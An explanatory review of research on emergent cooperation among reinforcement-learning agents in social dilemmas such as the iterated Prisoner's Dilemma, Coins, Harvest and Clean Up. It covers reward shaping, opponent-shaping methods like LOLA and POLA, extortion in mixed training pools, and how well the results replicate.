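# Emergent cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning: does it reproduce, and does it hold at scale?

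## What is emergent cooperation, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several such programs, or agents, in one environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Researchers call cooperation emergent when agents learn through this training to act for their mutual benefit, without being programmed to. They look for it mostly in small computer games that reward selfishness.

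### Learning terms

At each time step an agent observes some part of the game, takes an action and receives a reward, for instance 1 point for eating an apple. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning changes the network's weights. An episode is one play of the game from its start to its reset, often 1,000 steps, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. Most learning methods also discount future rewards. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, which encourages an agent to favour earlier rewards.

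Independent learners each update their own policy from their own experience and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained their agents this way in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* and pointed out that each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. In self-play, the agents train only with one another. With parameter sharing, all agents use the same neural network as their policy. They can still behave differently at a given moment because each observes its own surroundings, but they cannot develop separate policies.

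A run is one complete training from scratch. Its seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the network's starting weights. Two runs with the same code but different seeds can produce different results, so a single run is weak evidence of what a method does in general.

### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Leibo and colleagues' version, both receive 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator 0. A player always scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish players end with 1 point each instead of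 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, which means it is the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.

However, cooperating in a fishery or on a shared irrigation canal takes more than one move. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies and usually comes in degrees. In their game Gathering, two players compete for apples and can knock each other out with a beam. They measured how often each policy fired the beam, and classified policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above a higher threshold as defecting.

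Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players. Write C(k) for the average payoff of a cooperator when k of the other players cooperate, and D(k) for the payoff of a defector in the same company. A game with N players, together with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

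1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: C(N−1) > D(0).
2. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited: C(N−1) > C(0).
3. Fear or greed, or both, favours defection. Fear means that D(k) > C(k) when few others cooperate; greed means that D(k) > C(k) when many do.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots C(k) and D(k) as two lines over k. With two players, each line has only two points, so four numbers are enough to draw the diagram for a game. The numbers here come from the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues list for three classic games.

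| Game | Cooperator's line, C(0) to C(1) | Defector's line, D(0) to D(1) | Motive for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | Fear and greed |
| Chicken | 1 to 3 | 0 to 4 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 | Fear |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector's line is one point above the cooperator's line throughout. The gap at the left end is fear, and the gap at the right end is greed. The game is a dilemma because mutual cooperation (3, the right end of the cooperator's line) still pays more than mutual defection (1, the left end of the defector's line). In the Stag Hunt, the lines cross, so cooperating pays best when the partner cooperates.

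Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, reserve the term "social dilemma" for games in which no cooperative policies form an equilibrium. This excludes fear-only games such as the Stag Hunt. The distinction affects how much a result shows, because agents in a fear-only game have to learn to cooperate, but once they all do, none gains by defecting.

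In games richer than these, researchers cannot write the cooperative and defecting policies by hand, so they have to train them. Hughes and colleagues forced the behaviour by changing the game, for example by taking away some agents' ability to clean. For *SocialJax*, a suite of nine fast social-dilemma games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained cooperators on group payoff and defectors on individual payoff. The resulting Schelling diagram depends on how the policies are produced and how long they are trained, as well as on the game. In the two-player game Coins, the rules make it profitable to grab a partner's coins, yet the diagram measured in *SocialJax* showed fear without greed. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) drew diagrams after 500 and after 3,000 episodes and found different incentives.

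### The standard test games

The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma repeats the two-player game for many rounds and lets each player respond to earlier moves, which makes reciprocity possible. The best-known reciprocal strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Against a partner committed to tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is the best reply. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so agents that remember past moves may still learn to defect.

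Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced Coins, a game in which a red and a blue agent move over a small grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is its partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. The cooperative policy is to take only coins of one's own colour. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), selfish agents learned to take every coin, while agents that also valued their partner's payoff took only their own colour. The rules vary between papers. The grid is 8 by 8 in the 2017 paper and 5 by 5 in *D3C* (2020), and *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) sets the penalty at 1 point. The smaller penalty weakens the dilemma, because a pair that ignores colour then earns an average of half a point per coin instead of nothing.

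Harvest is a commons dilemma: each agent is tempted to deplete a resource that all share. Agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch with none left stays bare until the episode ends. In the original version, by Perolat and colleagues, agents can use a beam to remove a rival from play for 25 steps. Hughes and colleagues replaced this removal with a fine that takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the user. With a single apple nearby, the chance of regrowth per step is 1 per cent in the original, 0.5 per cent in the version by Hughes and colleagues and 0.1 per cent in *SocialJax*, so the same greedy policy does more lasting damage in the newer versions.

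Clean Up instead requires agents to contribute. Apples grow in an orchard only while a separate river stays reasonably clean, and waste keeps flowing into the river. Cleaning earns no reward and takes time away from collecting apples, so each agent does best if others clean. In the original version by Hughes and colleagues, the river starts too dirty for apples to grow until an agent cleans it, whereas in *SocialJax* it stays clean for the first 50 steps. Guo and colleagues found greed in this game, meaning that an agent earns more reward by staying in the orchard once enough others clean. They also found that apples grow only if at least three of the seven agents cooperate, so a single agent that discovers cleaning by chance gains little from it.

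### Three claims behind one word

The word "cooperation" covers three claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The most demanding claim is that selfish learners come to cooperate. Each agent trains on its own payoff and the payoffs form a dilemma, but cooperation still appears. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) make this claim for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Ordinary independent learners ended in mutual defection, while agents that accounted for how their own behaviour would change their partner's next learning step learned tit-for-tat. The researchers changed the learning rule but not the rewards.

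Other papers claim that agents with altered rewards cooperate. Hughes and colleagues subtracted from each agent's reward a penalty for earning less than others (envy, with weight α) and a penalty for earning more (guilt, with weight β):

U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's own payoff and the sums run over the other agents j. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who exploits a cooperator now values the outcome at 4 − 4β instead of 4, which is less than the 3 points of mutual cooperation when β exceeds one quarter. Greed is then no longer a reason to defect. Fear still is, and envy strengthens it because the exploited player's 0 becomes −4α. The altered game is a Stag Hunt. A result of this kind can show that building a certain preference into individuals leads a group to cooperate in a dilemma, but it doesn't show whether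 selfish agents would ever acquire that preference.

The remaining claim is that a team with a common reward coordinates. Training all agents on the group's payoff removes the dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' combined points are 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one defects and 2 if both do, so cooperating is better for everyone whatever the partner does. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe such training as equivalent to training one "super-agent" that controls both players. The task can still be hard. Guo and colleagues name two obstacles: an agent struggles to tell which of its own actions earned the shared reward, and it can collect that reward while others do the work. But temptation to defect doesn't explain such a team's failure, and its success doesn't show that agents can resist that temptation.

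Only the claims about selfish learners and about altered rewards concern social dilemmas. In practice, there is no sharp line between altered and common reward. In one method that Guo and colleagues tested, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and distributes the rest equally among the others. Reward is individual when s = 1 and common when s = 1/N, where N is the number of agents. A paper that uses such a method has to state s so that readers can tell how much of a dilemma was left.

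### Measures, and how they disagree

Group return, the sum of all agents' rewards, is the most common measure of cooperation. Some researchers divide it by the number of steps or agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) is a suite that tests trained agents with held-out co-players, which are partners they did not train with. It uses the average return of the trained agents, and proposes inequality and the effect on the co-players as secondary measures.

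Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe a group with mixed incentives, and they added three more. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards; a low value means that the apples ran out early. Peace is the average number of agents that no beam has put out of play. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' usual index of inequality:

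E = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j|) / (2N · Σ_i R_i)

where R_i is agent i's return. A value of 1 means equal returns. The lowest possible value depends on the size of the group. If one agent takes everything, E equals 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.1 for ten, so equality scores from groups of different sizes do not compare directly. The formula also breaks down when total return is close to zero or negative, as can happen in Coins or under heavy fines.

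Finally, researchers count cooperative acts, such as removing waste in Clean Up, leaving apples unpicked in Harvest, and collecting coins of the agent's own colour in Coins. An agent that grabs every coin also collects many of its own colour, so the share of its collected coins that are its own colour, which *D3C* reports, separates selfish from cooperative play better than the number of own-colour coins.

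One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. In the Harvest experiments of Perolat and colleagues, group return and sustainability recovered late in training while peace declined. The agents had learned to shoot each other out of the game, which left fewer of them to harvest the apples. Someone looking only at return would have concluded that the agents had solved the dilemma. Hughes and colleagues found that envious agents preserved the apples in Harvest by fining those that took too many, but the fines used up much of the group's gain.

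A count of cooperative acts is informative only alongside the return. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. Agents trained to be fully altruistic left more apples than agents with a common reward on all three Harvest maps (about 23 to 38, against 18 to 24), but they earned less (returns of 234 to 310, against 338 to 420) because they left apples for others that nobody ate. In the extreme case, agents collect nothing and the measure stays high, so an untrained agent that stands still would also score well.

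### Two kinds of scale

Population size, N, is the number of agents that learn or play together in one run. The number that learn can differ from the number that play. Agapiou and colleagues trained five agents for Coins, but only two played in any episode. With parameter sharing, seven agents may play while a single network learns. Parallel copies of an agent do not add to N. Hughes and colleagues ran 24 copies of each agent in separate games to gather experience faster, but only five agents ever played together.

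A run's training budget is its number of environment steps, its batch size and its network size. Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in Gathering, using networks with two 32-unit layers. Agapiou and colleagues gave each agent a billion steps. The default Clean Up setting in *SocialJax* is 300 million steps, gathered 1,000 at a time from each of 256 parallel games, which gives roughly 1,170 rounds of learning. Comparing step counts alone can be misleading, because batch size and network size also affect what agents learn. When Leibo and colleagues enlarged the networks, agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, a game about hunting in pairs. Enlarging the store of past experience from which the agents learned reduced defection in both games.

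## Which results have been reported, and how small were the experiments?

Researchers have led agents to cooperate in social dilemmas by changing their rewards, using learning rules that account for how other agents learn, and, most recently, training them against a varied pool of partners. The best-known results date from 2017 to 2024 and come from experiments with two or five players.

### Altered rewards

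The envy and guilt penalties that Hughes and colleagues used come from an economic model of games in which each player receives a single payoff. In Harvest and Clean Up, agents eat apples at different moments, so a comparison at one time step would mostly register who happened to be eating just then. The researchers therefore gave each agent j a running total of its recent rewards, which fades over time:

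e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t−1) + r_j(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. The two penalties compare these totals instead of the raw rewards, and the rest of the inequity-aversion formula stays the same.

The envy term (α) encourages an agent that is behind to close the gap, including by fining those ahead of it, while the guilt term (β) encourages an agent that is ahead to close it. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even this small guilt weight can matter, because an apple stays in the running total for many steps. If γλ were 0.95, for example, an agent that ate one apple while the others ate nothing would lose a total of 0.05 × 20 = 1 point to guilt, which cancels the reward for the apple.

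The two penalties helped in different games. In Clean Up, groups of five guilty agents settled into having two members clean consistently, while envy brought no improvement. In Harvest, envy helped a great deal even when only one of the five agents had it, and guilt helped only slightly. Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt helps in Clean Up because cleaning the river produces apples for others, which reduces guilt directly. Harvest requires restraint, and they argue that envy helps there because envious agents fine others just when they take too much. Delaying the penalties removed the benefit, which supports their view that the penalties work as early feedback about slow damage. They also found that guilt works only if most of the group has it, because the others can exploit a guilty agent.

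Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded something quite different: having an effect on what other agents do. Agent k's reward became a weighted sum of its reward from the game and an influence term:

c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent j's possible actions given what agent k actually did. The second averages over the other actions k could have taken. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ, and is zero if j ignores k. If j would turn left with probability 0.5 on average, but 0.9 after k's actual move, k earns about 0.37 points of influence before weighting.

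The influence reward does not take anyone's welfare into account, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. In their games, however, giving others useful information was a good way to gain influence. In one Clean Up run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when chasing an apple, so its movements signalled to the others that there were apples outside their field of view. In a separate test, one agent could let another out of a box or go on eating apples. An ordinary learner never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes.

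The researchers tested three versions of the influence reward. In the basic version, agents computed their influence from the other agents' actual policies. In the second, the reward applied to messages. In the third, each agent learned its own model of the others.

| Method | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from Hughes and colleagues | 275 | 750 |
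| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of others | 392 | 588 |

Jaques and colleagues concluded that influence had surpassed the previous best results, but no single version did so in both games. The version with a model of other agents did better than inequity aversion in Clean Up and worse in Harvest, and the other two did the reverse. Each influence result comes from the best settings from a random search for that method and game, with five seeds.

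The reported results also depend on which runs were kept. Jaques and colleagues dropped every Harvest run in which one agent never learned to collect apples, and say that Hughes and colleagues did the same. Group return is high in such runs because four harvesters deplete the apples less than five do, so dropping these runs lowers the averages. But it could still bias a comparison between methods if one produced more such runs than another. Jaques and colleagues do not report how many runs they dropped.

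A more direct alteration gives each agent a share in the others' rewards. In reward exchange, the *SocialJax* method in which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward, the formula is:

U_i = s · r_i + ((1 − s)/(N − 1)) · Σ r_j

The added term sums over the other agents, so it rewards an agent whenever any of them earns something. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and 4s for defecting. A player facing a defector gets 4(1 − s) for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation gives the higher payoff in both cases when s is below three quarters. Below that threshold, reward exchange removes both greed and fear, so the game is no longer a dilemma, whereas guilt removes only greed.

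Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes the same kind of preference as an angle θ:

U_i = cos θ · r_i + sin θ · (average reward of the others)

An angle of 0 degrees means pure selfishness, 45 degrees means equal weight on oneself and the average other, and 90 degrees means pure altruism. The threshold of three quarters in the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. A researcher can also set a target angle and penalize the agent when the ratio of the others' rewards to its own departs from that target.

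Jaques and colleagues tested such a preference by giving each agent its own reward plus η times the sum of the others' rewards. In both games, η = 0.85 worked best. With five agents, this gives the same balance as reward exchange with s ≈ 0.23, which is close to the fully common reward at s = 0.2. These agents earned more as a group than ordinary learners, but their individual returns were very unequal. In Clean Up, whenever the group return exceeded 20 points, at least one agent earned zero or less.

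### Learners that anticipate how others learn

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) is the learning rule with which Foerster and colleagues obtained tit-for-tat. Write θ1 and θ2 for the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V1 and V2 for their expected discounted returns. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the gradient with respect to θ1, which is the direction of change in θ1 that raises a quantity fastest; ∇₂ does the same for θ2. One LOLA update for agent 1 has four steps:

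1. Agent 1 predicts agent 2's next learning step, on the assumption that agent 2 simply increases its own return: Δθ2 = η · ∇₂V2, where η is the assumed step size.
2. It estimates its own return after that step: V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) ≈ V1 + (Δθ2)ᵀ ∇₂V1.
3. It computes how this estimate would change if it changed its own parameters. This includes the effect of θ1 on Δθ2, because agent 2 learns from games against agent 1.
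4. It updates its parameters, with step size δ: θ1 ← θ1 + δ · ∇₁V1 + δη · (∇₂V1)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V2.

An ordinary, or naive, learner would use only the term δ · ∇₁V1. The last term is new, and it multiplies the benefit to agent 1 of a change in agent 2's behaviour by agent 1's effect on the direction of agent 2's learning.

In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the new term is zero. Agent 2 gains one point by defecting whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 has no effect on what agent 2 learns. Memory changes this. As a simplified case, let agent 2 cooperate in a fraction q of the rounds, and let agent 1 cooperate with probability b after a defection and b + x after a cooperative move. The number x measures how strongly agent 1 reciprocates. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, the long-run averages per round are:

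V1 = 1 + 3q − (b + xq)

V2 = 1 + 3(b + xq) − q

Suppose x = 0.2, q = 0.5 and η = 0.1. Agent 2's gradient is 3x − 1 = −0.4, so agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will cooperate less. Reciprocating lowers agent 1's score in the short run. Its ordinary gradient for x is −q = −0.5, so a naive learner would reduce x. The LOLA term adds 0.1 × (3 − x) × 3 = 0.84, which brings the total to +0.34, so agent 1 reciprocates more. Once x passes one third, agent 2's gradient turns positive, and even a naive agent 2 starts learning to cooperate.

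Changing the baseline b does not affect agent 2's gradient, so b gets no such support and keeps falling. Agent 1 therefore learns to cooperate only in return for cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in 50 training runs of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round when they could calculate the gradients exactly, and naive pairs averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17, with more variation between runs. In 10 runs of Coins, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, whereas naive learners collected coins indiscriminately.

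These agents had access to each other's parameters, which separately developed agents would not normally have. When each agent had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour, the share of coins they collected that were their own colour fell to about 60 per cent.

Each LOLA agent also assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls the method inconsistent for this reason. The false assumption can push a pair of agents away from a point where learning should settle. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), LOLA agents press ahead because they expect the partner to give way. The original rule also holds ∇₂V1 fixed in step 3, and restoring the part this omits was key to a more stable version. Two agents that reach cooperation under LOLA may therefore not stay there, which matters for claims of convergence.

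Later methods dropped the explicit prediction and let an agent discover by trial and error how its partner learns. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) did this with a method called SHAPER. Each trial consists of many episodes against the same partner, which updates its policy after every episode. The SHAPER agent's network carries its memory from one episode to the next, so it can react to changes in the partner's behaviour. The agent updates this network only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all the episodes. An action that lowers its reward now but makes the partner easier to deal with later can therefore raise that total.

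Khan and colleagues averaged their two-player results over 100 seeds. In a grid-world version of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the SHAPER agent earned 22.4 per episode and its naive partner 21.5, while naive learners training together earned about 6 each. In Coins, the SHAPER agent exploited its partner, earning 4.6 while the partner earned −3.4. An older method, M-FOS, earned 3.1 in Coins and its partner earned 2.3, so the pair's combined reward was much higher. An agent that shapes its partner's learning does so for its own benefit, and whether the partner also benefits depends on the game. Khan and colleagues judged Coins inadequate for testing such methods because simple strategies are enough to shape a partner there.

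SHAPER relies on an evolutionary search, which tries out random variations of the network. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived a gradient for the same kind of problem. Their method needs neither second derivatives nor access to the partner's parameters. The difficulty it addresses is that a naive partner usually learns from a batch of B parallel games at once. An action in one game affects the rest of that episode in that game only, but through the partner's update it affects later episodes in all B games. The method therefore gives each action this credit:

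(1/B) · (reward in the rest of this episode, in this game) + (1/B) · (reward in all later episodes, summed over all B games)

The method multiplies the credit by the gradient of the action's log-probability and sums the results over all actions and games. Suppose B = 100, and a defection gains the agent 1 point now but makes the partner slightly less cooperative, which later loses the agent 0.05 points in each game. Averaged over the 100 games, the credit is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so the agent learns not to defect. If the credit came only from the game in which the agent defected, it would be 1 − 0.05 = +0.95, and the agent would learn to defect. Meulemans and colleagues reported cooperation and high returns in standard social dilemmas, including a harder game adapted from the Melting Pot suite.

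### Training against a mixed pool

All these shaping methods need either a model of the partner's learning step or a slow learner paired with a fast one. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports cooperation in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma without either. Its agents use in-context learning, meaning a network with fixed weights changes its behaviour during a game based on its memory of the earlier rounds.

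Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities. These were the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents received no label identifying which kind of partner they faced, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm, treats the other player as part of the environment. Their second method, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choices towards actions with better simulated results. Agents of both kinds learned to cooperate with each other, in results averaged over 10 seeds.

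The explanation is extortion, which means rewarding a partner's cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile while keeping most of the gain. In the simplified game above, let agent 1 never cooperate after a defection (b = 0) and cooperate half the time after cooperation (x = 0.5). A partner that always defects earns 1 point per round, and one that always cooperates earns 1.5. A partner that adapts will therefore learn to cooperate, and agent 1 then earns 3.5. The partner is exposed to extortion because it adapts, and one that defected whatever happened would be immune.

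Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages with the predictive agents. They first trained an agent only against the fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good reply to each within a single game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two such extorting agents against each other. Each rewarded cooperation to some extent and responded to the other's rewards, so cooperation rose within games and learning then reinforced it. In the simplified game, if both agents play x = 0.5, each gets 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both have reason to cooperate more. In the mixed pool, the fixed strategies keep the agents adaptive, and the other learners exploit that adaptiveness until both sides cooperate.

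Two ablations, which repeat an experiment with one ingredient removed, support this account. In the first, the researchers told each agent at the start of a game whom it was facing, and gave it the five probabilities if the partner was a fixed strategy. The agents no longer had to work out how to respond from their partner's moves, and they ended in mutual defection. In the second, the researchers removed the fixed strategies from the pool, and the agents again ended in mutual defection. This ablation also replaced the predictive agents' pre-training games with random sequences of moves. The A2C agents had no pre-training, so their defection is clearer evidence that the mixed pool matters.

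The staged experiment was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extorting agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also suggest that the result offers a scalable route to cooperation among agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI systems. The evidence for that is still thin, because the experiments used only one two-player game with two possible moves and a small recurrent network with 128 hidden units. Each agent also played half its games against non-learning strategies that the researchers supplied.

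### The size of the experiments

The table lists what the papers state about the main experiments on inequity aversion, social influence, LOLA and in-context inference.

| Experiment | Agents | Training length | Runs | Reward | Code released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion in Clean Up and Harvest (Hughes and colleagues) | 5 | Not stated in the text | Not stated | Altered: envy or guilt penalty | Not stated |
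| Social influence in Clean Up and Harvest (Jaques and colleagues) | 5 | Not stated in the text | 5 at the best settings | Altered: influence term | Games only |
| LOLA in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (Foerster and colleagues) | 2 | Not stated in the text | 50 | Individual | Yes |
| LOLA in Coins (Foerster and colleagues) | 2 | Not stated in the text | 10 | Individual | Yes |
| Mixed pool, predictive agents, in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (Weis and colleagues) | 2 | 60 million rounds, plus 20 million for pre-training | 10 | Individual | No link in the main text |

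In the two experiments with five agents, the researchers altered the rewards. Every row with individual reward has two agents, as do the SHAPER experiments. The table therefore contains no case of selfish learners coming to cooperate in a group of more than two.

The run counts are hard to compare because the experiments differ so much in size. In the LOLA experiments on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy consists of five probabilities, so 50 runs take little compute. In Clean Up and Harvest, where each agent learns from images with a recurrent network, there were only five runs.

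Training length is the hardest figure to determine. Jaques and colleagues phased in the influence reward over a period that they varied from 20 million to 350 million steps, which suggests that some runs lasted hundreds of millions of steps. Weis and colleagues report that their A2C agents had not yet converged after 70,000 training iterations, when cooperation was only beginning to increase.

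## Do the results hold when other people repeat them?

Researchers can repeat a published experiment in three ways. They can reproduce it by running the original code with the original settings. Matching numbers confirm that the paper reported its experiment correctly, but any bug in the code will affect both runs. Researchers can also write new code from the paper's description, which is a good test of whether the result depended on details the paper left out. Or they can test the same claim in a different game or with different agents. Success in a new setting is the best evidence that a claim is general, but failure is hard to interpret because the new setting may have caused it.

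The last two are replications. For agents that learn to cooperate by trial and error, most of the evidence comes from experiments in new settings. Formal replications are easier to find for language-model agents, which play the game without being trained on it.

### What it takes to match a published result

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, Walton and Lisy (2021) checked reimplemented learning methods unusually thoroughly. The developers of OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and algorithms, had rewritten many published algorithms for it, and Walton and Lisy compared these versions with the results in the original papers. Their study shows how much work a fair comparison takes, but it has no bearing on cooperation itself because it covers only two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

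Poker strategies can be measured by their exploitability, which is the average of what each of the two players could gain by switching to the best possible reply while the other player stays the same. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain 0.2 per hand and the other 0.1, exploitability is 0.15. Where the original papers gave no table of results, Walton and Lisy read the target values off the published graphs.

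Walton and Lisy matched or exceeded the published performance in most cases, but often only after searching for suitable settings. For example, OpenSpiel's version of one algorithm used a neural network, whereas the original used regression trees. With the library's published network size, it fell short of the original result, which would have counted as a failed replication if they had stopped there. They then tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and at 0.001 it beat the original.

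A replication can match the original's overall performance and still rank the methods differently. For a group of policy-gradient methods, Walton and Lisy reached a final exploitability comparable to the original after 10 million iterations, but could not reproduce the learning curves. A variant that had done worse than its rivals in the original paper also did relatively better in the replication.

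One method, Exploitability Descent, reproduced only in part. It improves each policy against the strongest opponent it could face. Its neural-network version matched the published results in Kuhn poker, a game with very few possible situations. In more complex games, the same search over settings did not help, and some runs never improved. The tabular version, which stores a separate entry for each situation, converged as expected.

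In social dilemmas, replicators can't use exploitability to tell whether agents have learned to cooperate. Permanent mutual defection in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium, so its exploitability is zero, as it is for a cooperative equilibrium. Replicators have to compare returns and behaviour instead, and both depend on the exact rules of the game.

### LOLA with tables and with networks

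Among the trained agents, the clearest successful repetition is of LOLA, a learning rule that takes account of a partner's next learning step. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) tested it in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory. With tabular policies, naive learners ended up always defecting and LOLA agents found tit-for-tat, as Foerster and colleagues had reported. The repetition was not fully independent, because Jakob Foerster co-wrote both papers.

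Zhao and colleagues then varied the reward for cooperating. If c of the two players cooperate, each player receives c·f/2, and each cooperator loses 1. The game is a dilemma when f is between 1 and 2, and f = 4/3 gives the same incentives as the original game. They counted a run as successful if the pair earned more than 80 per cent of the best possible joint reward and each agent's probability of cooperating after its partner defected was below 0.65. The second condition excludes agents that cooperate unconditionally.

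After tuning, tabular LOLA succeeded in every run in the dilemma range, with 20 runs per setting. When neural networks replaced the tables, LOLA failed at the lower values of f, where cooperation is least rewarded. In 10 seeds with recurrent networks that could remember the entire game, LOLA agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to always defect.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to LOLA's dependence on how a policy is parameterised, as well as on what the policy does. Suppose a parameter θ sets the probability of cooperating, and we rewrite it as θ = 2u. Both versions can express the same behaviour. But the gradient with respect to u is twice as large, and each change in u changes θ by twice as much, so a step with the same learning rate moves θ four times as far. In LOLA, this can change which policies the agents end up with, as well as how fast they learn.

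They demonstrated this with the five-number policies of the Prisoner's Dilemma. After they rewrote these policies, making an agent more likely to cooperate with a partner that had just exploited it also made it less likely to cooperate in every other situation, by twice as much on the underlying scale. The rewritten form could still represent every original policy, but LOLA never found tit-for-tat.

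Their remedy, POLA, measures the size of a learning step by the change in behaviour. Agent 1 looks for the new policy π1′ that maximizes:

V1(π1′, π2′) − β · D(π1 ‖ π1′)

Here V1 is agent 1's expected return, and π2′ is the policy that agent 2 would adopt after its own update in response to π1′. D measures how differently the old and new policies behave, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. None of these terms depends on how the policies are represented, so in the ideal version two networks that behave alike receive equivalent updates. The practical versions only approximate this, and they usually need many simulated games per update. Agents trained with them learned to reciprocate much more reliably than agents trained with LOLA, including when their networks used the full history of the game.

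These results support the broad claim that an agent can lead a selfish partner to cooperate by anticipating how the partner learns. They also narrow the original claim about LOLA, which holds when policies are small tables but becomes unreliable when they are neural networks.

### One name, several Coin Games

The evidence from Coins, which many papers call the Coin Game, is more confusing. The original LOLA agents mostly collected coins of their own colour. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin, and their later training was highly unstable. POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative score.

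The two experiments used different games and learning rules, so this is not clearly a failed replication. In Foerster and colleagues' game, each new coin has a random colour, while in Zhao and colleagues' game the colour switches every time an agent picks up a coin, so the two colours appear equally often. Luck plays a larger part when colours are random. Out of 20 coins, the split is 13 to 7 or more uneven in about a quarter of episodes. Foerster and colleagues also approximated the partner's response with a first-order formula, whereas Zhao and colleagues calculated through the partner's update directly, which in their experience usually works better. Zhao and colleagues warn that their LOLA results in this game cannot be compared directly with the original ones.

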